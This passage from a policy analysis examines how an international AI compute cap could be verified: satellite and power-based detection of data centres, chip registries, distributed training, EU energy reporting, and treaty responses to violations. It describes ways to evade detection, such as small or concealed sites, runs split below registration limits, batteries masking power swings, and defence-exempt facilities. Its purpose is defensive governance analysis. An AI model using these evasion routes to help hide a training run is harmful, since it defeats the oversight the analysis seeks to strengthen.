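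The first two problems concern chips and factories that inspectors know about, and both have a crude remedy that works at any scale. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building, and governments can stop the few factories that make AI chips. Neither remedy works on a building that inspectors haven't found. A lower cap makes the search harder, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more ordinary buildings to rule out. If chip tracking works, though, states need to search only once, because no new chips will reach hidden sites after the agreement starts.

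### What shows from outside

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre from above. Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images of AI sites.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

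Builders of data centres with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually choose air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre shipping container cooled by air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity use also makes large data centres easier to find than small ones. A data centre draws steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power on that scale, but inspectors could conceivably check them all. Above 1 megawatt, the range is 1,325 to 30,000 data centres, plus large hotels and cold stores. A hidden site using 100 kilowatts would be one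 of millions of ordinary business customers in the United States alone.

Foreign inspectors would need the host country's help to get utility records, although energy reporting rules could make sharing some of them routine. These records would also miss a data centre that generates its own power and stays off the grid. Satellites can photograph sites without the host country's permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them.

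The best public test of satellite detection used a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites are also very few, since even a program that recognised half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites in the test. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

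In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues similarly think intelligence services can probably locate sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Finding a data centre in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI often gets an exact address from written sources such as building permits, then uses images to follow construction. Its *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it will miss some sites because no news report, rumour or database mentions them. Epoch AI adds that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant compute. A site just under 100 megawatts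 has room for nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable.

A government could instead use software to scan every building in a rival country, but false alarms become a problem. If the software wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, scanning a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

A picture of a data centre also doesn't show which chips are inside. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips don't look very distinctive and that many existing data centres have enough power for a secret cluster. Better chips will make such a cluster easier to hide. Nvidia's GB200 does about 1.8 times as much work per watt as an H100, so a secret cluster of GB200s would need little more than half the electricity of an H100 cluster with the same computing power.

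All these detection limits assume nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment could help confirm a suspected underground site, but only from nearby. Baker and colleagues think inspectors would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or have very good security.

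### Which caps depend on sites that satellites can find

The table shows how long each size of cluster would need at the standard conversion.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Usually, unless somebody hides it |
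| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | Probably not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years | No |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years | No |

In the last row, 16 H100s take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's estimate of 730 days is shorter because Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, a developer would need about two-fifths of the time shown in every row.

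A small cluster can break a high cap only if its owner is willing to wait. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an Epoch AI formula for the longest training run worth starting:

longest useful run in years = 1 / (h + s + i)

Here h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, training efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. When these grow quickly, a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake a slow run. At recent growth rates (37%, 200% and 250% a year), the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the draft treaty the rates would fall to 6%, 50% and 3%, which makes it about two years. A treaty that succeeded in slowing AI would therefore make it more worthwhile to cheat with a long, slow training run.

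A training run of four and a half months needs about 21,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^26 FLOP and 210,000 to reach 10^27. A two-year run needs 4,000 for 10^26 and 40,000 for 10^27. Breaking the 10^27 cap that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose would therefore require sites that satellites can normally find. Breaking a 10^26 cap would require such sites only if the developer wanted to finish quickly. A two-year run needs just 400 H100-equivalents to reach 10^25 and 40 to reach 10^24, so satellites would do almost nothing to enforce a cap at either level.

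A high cap may not stay high enough for satellites to help. If the parties lowered a cap of 10^27 to keep pace with better training methods, it would reach 10^26 after 2.1 years if the methods improved threefold each year, or after 1.3 years if they improved sixfold.

### Purchases, people and intelligence services

To find smaller sites, states would have to rely mostly on records and human sources. Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of cluster it could help foreign inspectors find. They consider sales records and whistleblowers very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites only somewhat useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents and no help at 100. These ratings are based on expert judgement, not trials.

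At about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips for a site of 10,000 cost $310 million, and those for a site of 100 cost $3.1 million. Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by comparing declared clusters with several years of sales records from chip and server manufacturers. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government project will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Baker and colleagues would also check suppliers of the other specialised equipment that data centres need.

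Smuggling weakens this method. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s gathered in one place could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

Scher and colleagues would have authorities monitor the largest clusters first: those above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100-equivalents need 11.7 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 100 need 117 days, so a cluster of either size would come under monitoring just before it could finish a run of that size. But an owner with 900 H100-equivalents could finish a prohibited run in 13 days, and the authorities might not find the cluster until day 100.

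Whistleblowers become more useful as a secret project grows. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance of at least one report that year is 39%, and with 500 it is 99%. If a government chose loyal staff and threatened them, cutting each person's chance to 0.1%, these figures would fall to 5% and 39%. Rahman accordingly rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states.

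The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman wants a parallel programme for reporting unauthorised training. Such a programme would still have trouble reaching people inside a foreign government's project.

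Inspectors can also demand to see a suspected site at short notice, which is called a challenge inspection. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia each inspected the other's nuclear facilities this way 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. At that rate, visiting 1,325 data centres would take more than 70 years, so challenge inspections are useful for following up a lead but not for searching a country.

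Many of those leads would have to come from intelligence services. IFP, an American policy institute, recommended in August 2026 that intelligence services develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. Nobody outside these services knows how small a site they can find. A government that found a site through a spy might refuse to show its evidence, but it could still ask for the address to be inspected.

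### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also divide a training run among many sites, each too small to need registration. Training normally needs much faster connections than the internet provides between sites, but an ordinary internet connection can be enough if the sites compress their updates and exchange them less often.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute computing power. Both could make a training run harder to detect and to shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares dividing up training in this way to splitting bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit.

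The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the lowest proposed cap. Rahman built a simulator, based on published experiments, to estimate the hardware cost of larger runs. It assumes that every site stays within the draft treaty's 16-chip limit and that the run lasts no more than about two years. The estimates are about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

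The cost rises so steeply because training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Rahman estimates that the model from the 10^26 FLOP run would be only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates for the largest runs are also the least certain, because the simulator extrapolates to as many as 250 times more copies of the model, training in parallel, than the experiments used. A cheat aiming for 10^26 FLOP would save a great deal of money by hiding one cluster of a few thousand chips instead, so distributed training is mainly a threat to low caps.

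Satellites and power meters are of little use against such small sites, but a network of them still needs chips, money and staff. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) proposes a second registration limit that would force the network to use more of all three. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to register even if its computing speed were below the existing limit. With less memory at each site, a cheat would have to train a smaller model or divide it among sites, which wastes compute. MIRI estimates that secretly training a frontier-scale model would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret.

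Rahman's full study, published in May, is more cautious. It estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP by roughly 50% and concludes that no single measure would defeat a determined state. The table gives its ratings.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
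| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four together and rejects the last two. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but accepts that competent adversaries might evade this monitoring. It also considers lowering the size at which clusters must register, which would make chip tracking more intrusive.

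MIRI's argument about technicians is much stronger for high caps than for low ones. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take thousands of sites, so somebody would probably talk. But a small, loyal team could maintain the handful of sites needed to reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's own treaty. The memory limit would make little difference at that scale.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more general objection from a critic, Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. The paper warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Searching for large buildings would then fail, but a registry could still account for the chips, because a distributed run needs more of them than a centralised one. Most chips already in use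 cannot report their location, and manufacturers cannot add the feature to many of them, so Rahman expects this gap in tracking to last until those chips wear out.

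## Power, water and carbon: how energy limits relate to safety limits

Every AI chip needs electricity, including chips that cannot report their location. Some governments already make data-centre owners declare how much electricity they use. So inspectors could use energy records to help check a compute limit, or governments could limit electricity instead of FLOP.

### Electricity use and what holds it back

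Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity demand. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and projects that their use will triple by 2030.

The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh a year, an average of 108 GW, is hard to reconcile with the recent growth in chips. If chip stocks kept growing at their recent rate, they would reach 340 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 and need 340 GW. Google's new site in Fort Wayne, Indiana, is much more efficient, with about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Even at that efficiency, the chips would need 154 GW. Either chips will have to become more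 efficient still, or the IEA's forecast is too low, or shortages will slow the growth.

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists new transmission lines, grid connections, transformers and gas turbines among the bottlenecks for AI, along with memory and advanced packaging for chips. Memory will probably stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

Because grid connections in the United States are slow, many developers plan to build gas-fired generators on site. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building, and the IEA thinks that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It doubts that this will always be faster than waiting for the grid, because orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers cannot keep up. On-site generation is also wasteful, because a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more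 generating capacity than the data centre needs.

These bottlenecks slow the whole industry, but they do not stop a company from using a site it already has for one very large training run.

### The largest sites and how regions differ

Epoch AI estimates each data center's IT power, which is the power used by computing equipment, excluding cooling. It put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW in September and raised the estimate to 1,246 MW on 27 November, which puts the site ahead of the Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle at 1,037 MW in early November and gave the city of San Diego's average draw as about 800 MW for comparison. About 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

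The last two columns of the table assume that a whole site works on one run of 10^26 FLOP at the standard conversion.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Electricity for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 2 days | 59 GWh |
| Meta Prometheus, United States | 676 MW | 770,000 | 4 days | 61 GWh |
| Google Fort Wayne, United States | 173 MW | 383,000 | 8 days | 31 GWh |
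| Stargate UAE, United Arab Emirates | 200 MW | 253,000 | 11 days | 55 GWh |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 36 days | 146 GWh |
| Huawei Wuhu, China | 197 MW | 53,000 | 55 days | 258 GWh |

The United States has the chips but is short of grid capacity. North America accounts for 80% of the power in the giant data centres that companies proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Companies plan to run the largest of these projects without a grid connection. The IEA expects data centres to cause almost half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030.

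China is adding electricity supply quickly, but its own chips need far more power for the same work. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that China's electricity use will grow 5.5% this year, compared with close to 2% in the United States. Huawei's Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia, draws about as much power as the Fort Wayne site but has about a fifth of the computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) expects Horinger to reach 351 MW in early 2028, with 141,000 H100-equivalents. It would then use twice as much power as Fort Wayne does now and still have fewer H100-equivalents.

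The European Union has the most developed energy rules for data centres and also wants to triple its data-centre capacity. The Gulf now hosts American companies. OpenAI's Stargate UAE began operating in early December 2026 and could reach 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks. But the IEA warns that the conflict in the Middle East may affect where companies choose to build.

### What one training run uses

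At the standard conversion, 10^26 FLOP takes 69 GWh. Colossus 2's IT equipment would use that much in 2.3 days, or three days on the September estimate, and the total is 0.6% of what the site would use in a year at full power. All data centres together used 7,000 times as much in 2025. About 6,200 American homes use 69 GWh in a year.

Cooling and other site equipment add to this. Epoch AI assumes that at peak load a site run by a company like Google or Amazon draws 1.2 times its IT power, and other sites 1.4 times. Multiplying by this ratio, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), gives a total of 83 to 97 GWh.

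Water use depends heavily on the cooling system. A proposed European label would give its best grade to data centres that take in no more than 0.10 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, and its worst to those that take in more than 1.00 litre, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 7 million litres at the lower rate and 69 million at the higher, or roughly 3 and 28 Olympic swimming pools. These figures exclude the water used by power stations.

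Carbon emissions depend on the source of the electricity. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. Dividing that by 485 TWh gives 0.36 kg per kilowatt-hour, so the run would cause 30,000 to 35,000 tonnes of emissions. A site powered mainly by nuclear or solar energy could train an equally dangerous model with far lower emissions.

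### Why a cap on training runs saves little energy

Most of an AI company's electricity goes to work other than training the models it releases. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that training released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released.

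If a company spends half of its compute budget on research and 10% to 23% of that half on final training runs, those runs take 5% to 11% of the budget. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the computation, and probably of the electricity, is somewhat higher. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which would use 16.6 TWh over a full year. Giving up a run of 10^27 FLOP would free 690 GWh, or 4% of that annual total.

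Even that saving would probably disappear. Demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so the company could sell the freed capacity within days and would keep the chips running. A cap might increase electricity use, because developers that cannot train larger models may let existing ones reason for longer. The IEA says that reasoning, video and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply.

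The world total would change even less. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If final runs took 5% to 11% of these developers' compute, banning all those runs would affect at most about 5% of the world's AI compute.

Limits that keep chips idle, or stop factories from making them, would save much more electricity. Switching off a 100 MW site for a year saves 876 GWh, nearly as much as thirteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP use. MIRI's draft treaty could therefore cut electricity use substantially as a side effect if verification often failed and inspectors had to shut sites down.

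### Would a limit on power stop dangerous training?

Governments could instead cap the power that each data centre draws. Compliance would be easy to check because the grid company already has a meter, and nobody would need to see the model. The company could also enforce the cap by cutting the supply.

However, the level would have to be very low. The table shows, for each compute cap, the largest site that could not reach it in a single run. It uses Rahman's estimates of the longest run worth starting, which are four and a half months now and two years under a treaty.

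| Compute cap | Power limit, 4.5-month run | Same run with chips as efficient as Fort Wayne's | Power limit, two-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.2 MW | 0.1 MW | 0.04 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 MW | 1 MW | 0.4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 21 MW | 10 MW | 4 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 210 MW | 95 MW | 40 MW |

To enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP by restricting power, governments would have to limit each site to 21 MW at most, a sixtieth of Colossus 2's power. All six sites in the earlier table would be illegal, whether they trained models or answered customers' questions. If the limit applied to ordinary data centres too, it would also affect banks, hospitals and video services that have nothing to do with frontier AI. If it applied only to AI, inspectors would have to find out which sites contained AI chips, and could then count the chips.

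A power limit would also become outdated faster than a compute cap. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025 while its compute quadrupled, so compute per watt grew by about a third each year. Training methods also improve three- to sixfold a year. Together, these gains let a developer with a fixed power supply increase its effective training compute four- to eightfold in one year and 16- to 64-fold in two. Under a fixed compute cap, the two-year increase is 9- to 36-fold.

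A limit on power would also be unequal between countries. Per watt, Fort Wayne has almost five times as much computing power as Horinger and about eight times as much as Wuhu. China would have little reason to sign a treaty that gave American companies that advantage, and every country would have a strong incentive to develop more efficient chips.

Finally, a developer could split its chips among many sites. Sixty sites of 21 MW could hold as many chips as Colossus 2, and training across them would waste much less compute than training across thousands of tiny ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better chips and low-bandwidth training methods will make any limit tied to site size harder to maintain.

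A limit on the total power a country uses for AI would be more useful, but like a cap on chip production, it would slow AI work in general without preventing any particular training run. A country limited to 10 GW could still use 1 GW to reach 10^26 FLOP in three days.

### European energy rules

Since 2024, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) has required every data centre in the EU with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report its energy use. Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They give the site's owner, operator, municipality and opening date, along with its installed IT power, floor area, water use, waste heat and renewable energy. They measure the energy going into the whole site and into the computing equipment separately, and must include backup generators. They must keep a record of their meters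 and measuring points for at least ten years.

A second rule would use these data to give each data centre a public label. The Commission proposed a rating scheme on 21 September 2026, and Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due in 2027. In the July draft that Linklaters describes, each site gets a grade from A to G for its PUE and another for water. Operators would have to measure IT energy at each server rack, closer to the chips than the current rule requires.

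Neither rule limits how much energy a data centre may use. The Commission is also working on minimum performance standards. Its consultation closes on 14 December, and it plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027 (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026).

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that does not know the energy figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Such an estimate is reasonable for an environmental record, but it cannot be used to check the compute a developer declares, because it is calculated from that same declaration.

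### Chinese and American rules

Chinese policy focuses on efficiency. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, national plans for new data centres set PUE standards and promote liquid cooling. A 2024 government plan called for a PUE of at most 1.25 at new large sites by the end of 2025.

Such standards reduce waste, but they also let a site do more computing with the same power supply. With a 100 MW grid connection, a site with a PUE of 1.4 can give its chips 71 MW. Improving the PUE to 1.2 raises that to 83 MW, enough for 17% more training computation in the same time. European performance standards could have the same effect.

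In the United States, the most relevant rules are state and local. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to protect its grid from very large new customers. Customers that need 75 MW or more and connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. In the same year, several counties in Georgia and Indiana temporarily banned new data centres while they rewrote their planning rules. A county ban stops construction for a few months but does not affect sites already running, and a developer can build in the next county.

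The IEA recommends a softer version of the Texas approach, in which a data centre gets its grid connection sooner if it agrees to use less when the grid is short of power. Equipment for cutting a site's power quickly would also help anyone who had to halt a training run. But an owner with gas turbines on site could keep training after the grid operator cut the supply. A law written for blackouts also gives nobody the authority to cut power to stop a model's training.

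### What inspectors could learn from energy reports

The European threshold of 500 kW corresponds to about 500 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the size that can be reliably found in satellite images. The number depends on the chips, and would be 240 at Horinger's efficiency and 1,100 at Fort Wayne's.

That reporting threshold is low enough for a high compute cap. A site with 500 H100-equivalents would need 16 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. It would need 19 months to reach 10^25, which someone evading the cap might be willing to wait, and 58 days to reach 10^24. For a cap as low as MIRI's, the reporting threshold would have to fall to about 16 kW, and many ordinary server rooms would then have to report.

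Inspectors could use the reports to rule sites out. A site that used less than 15 GWh of IT energy in a year cannot have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in that year, even with chips as efficient as Fort Wayne's and twice the usual training speed. To enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could set aside every site that drew less than 1.7 MW on average, unless they suspected that several sites were being used together for one run.

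The reports would also help check the chip registry. Suppose a site has registered 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 88 GWh a year at full power, but reports 150 GWh of IT energy. The other 62 GWh could come from ordinary servers or from about 7,000 unregistered H100-equivalents, so an inspector would have a reason to visit.

Without such data, estimates of computing capacity are uncertain even for the largest sites. In November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 363,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole of Stargate UAE. A declared meter reading would reduce that kind of error considerably.

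Some energy policies could make inspection harder, though. During AI training, a site's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, which strains the grid, so operators are installing batteries to smooth the load. The IEA expects 20 to 25 GW of batteries in data centres by 2030. The building-wide meters described earlier detect training by these same swings, and a battery between the meter and the chips would hide them. Inspectors would have to put their meter between the battery and the chips. The European rule already measures IT energy there, where power leaves the backup supply, but it requires only a yearly total, and detecting training would take readings many times a second.

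### Where the reports fall short

Yearly electricity totals come too late to stop a training run. An operator does not have to report the electricity used by a run in January 2026 until May 2027. At a large site, a run of 10^26 FLOP also uses too small a share of the year's electricity to be noticeable in the total. At a 10 MW site, the same run would use most of the year's electricity, so the reports are most informative about the medium-sized sites that are hard to monitor by satellite.

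Operators take the measurements themselves. The July draft leaves the possibility of certification or auditing to a review due by the end of 2028. The ten-year record of meters would help a later auditor, but not much if the owner had bypassed a meter.

The reports also do not show whether the equipment is an AI cluster, because installed IT power covers every kind of server, as well as storage and network equipment. Electricity use alone cannot identify an AI cluster either, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A treaty would need to make operators also report at least the number and type of their AI chips.

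A harder problem is that the reports are confidential. The Commission and the country where a site is located can see its report but must keep it secret, and the public sees only national and European totals. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, writes that confidentiality and commercial sensitivity have already caused difficulties under the reporting rule. The new labels would be public, but a PUE grade does not show how many chips a site has. A treaty body with American and Chinese inspectors could not lawfully receive the individual reports unless the EU changed the rule.

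According to EUDCA, the European data-centre industry's association, data centres that serve only defence or civil protection do not have to report. A government that wanted to hide a prohibited training run would naturally put it in one of them. The parties could require a confidential declaration of these sites' total power, with no detail about their work, but armed forces would probably resist even that.

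Most of the world's AI chips are outside Europe. Grid companies elsewhere have similar data, but the IEA finds that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Grid records miss off-grid sites, but these sites leave other traces because they need turbines, pipelines and usually permits. Turbines are scarce enough that manufacturers' order books could show where large off-grid sites will appear.

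### Joining the two aims

The best argument for combining energy and safety policy is political. Few people have an opinion on how many FLOP a training run should use, but many care about their electricity bills. The IEA reports growing opposition to data centres, mainly over prices and the environment, and cites surveys showing wider worries about AI's effects on jobs and society. A proposal that addressed several of these concerns could attract more support than one about superintelligence alone. It would also be quicker to set up, because European operators already have meters, reporting forms and a database, and governments regard energy statistics as much less sensitive than details of AI models.

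But the two aims conflict in practice. An energy regulator wants more computing from each kilowatt-hour, while a safety regulator may want less computing overall. The energy regulator would also approve of a large cluster that ran on nuclear power and used little water, and whose owner paid for its grid connection. If governments had justified a cap on training by the emissions from training, they would have no reason to refuse that cluster, however dangerous the model being trained on it.

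The climate argument is also too weak to support a strict cap. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035, and final training runs are a small part of that. The IEA also says that data centres do not always raise electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs. If governments promoted a compute limit as a way to cut bills and emissions, voters would soon see that it had done neither, and opponents could use this to get it repealed.

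Like any national rule on compute, energy limits could also push development abroad, where inspectors may have less access. This may serve energy policy by relieving strain on the local grid, but it weakens a safety agreement unless the new host country has also signed.

It therefore makes more sense for energy and safety rules to share data than to share a limit. Governments could use one set of meters for both and set the compute cap separately, based on what models can do. At present, an operator gains little by falsifying its energy report. But if the same report could lead to an inspection or a shutdown, an operator with something to hide would have a strong reason to lie, and the penalties for a false report would have to be much heavier than those in an energy efficiency law.

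## Responding to violations and deciding when to relax the limit

Power readings that look like a training run, or an energy report that doesn't match the chip registry, are grounds for suspicion but don't prove a violation. Someone has to decide how much evidence justifies a visit, a shutdown or a penalty. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include challenge inspections, but only four include kill switches, which disable chips on command.

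### Who decides at each step

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a full sequence of responses to violations. It divides most of the powers between the Executive Council, led by the United States and China, and the technical body beneath it.

| Response | Who decides | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation | Any member state | A concern about compliance |
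| Challenge inspection | The Council, by consensus | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities |
| Pausing an approved training run | The technical body | Signs of worrying abilities or behaviour |
| Switching chips off | The technical body | Checks that cannot rule out prohibited work |
| Cutting off new chips | The technical body, which must authorise every transfer | No set standard, but members normally get approval and outsiders a refusal |
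| Calling for sanctions or the surrender of chips | The Council, by consensus | A finding that a state broke the agreement |
| Cyberattack, seizure or military strike | Any member state | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence |

An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the state that complained isn't satisfied, it can ask the Council for an inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and in the meantime officials from another member may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

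The technical body can have chips switched off without proving wrongdoing. This low standard is reasonable because the step is easy to reverse. A developer can resume a lawful run from the last saved version of the model, and on the earlier estimate of $1.7 million a day for 100,000 idle chips, a mistaken one-hour stop wastes about $70,000 of hardware time.

The draft requires "credible evidence" for the use of force, which sounds little stricter than the "credible information" needed for an inspection, even though force is much harder to undo. An inspection also needs the consent of the whole Council, whereas a single state can decide to attack and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. The state should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, but it may skip these in an emergency. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is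 an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption would cover a university that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, although a strike against it would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

### When the United States or China is the suspect

Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States could block an inspection on its own territory, and China could block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The two countries would also appoint the Director-General and could amend the agreement for every member without the others' consent. Other states could raise concerns and suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

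Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers and that a small council can act quickly. Each of the two would also run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body knows, so neither could use its veto to keep the other from learning about a violation. A veto could still block a joint response, so the real penalties against a leading power would be those its rival could impose alone.

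Force is the least believable of these. Under the draft, members would promise not to treat a "measured" strike as a provocation and not to retaliate. Neither government seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on one of its own data centres, and an attack based on a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues reply that states will consider force regardless of any treaty. They think explicit rules would deter cheating and make abuse less likely, since an attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

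A more believable threat is that the other side will resume its own AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this as a game between two countries. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and nobody responds in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that catches its rival cheating does better by restarting (1.0) than by waiting (0.6), so the threat is credible. If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

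p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

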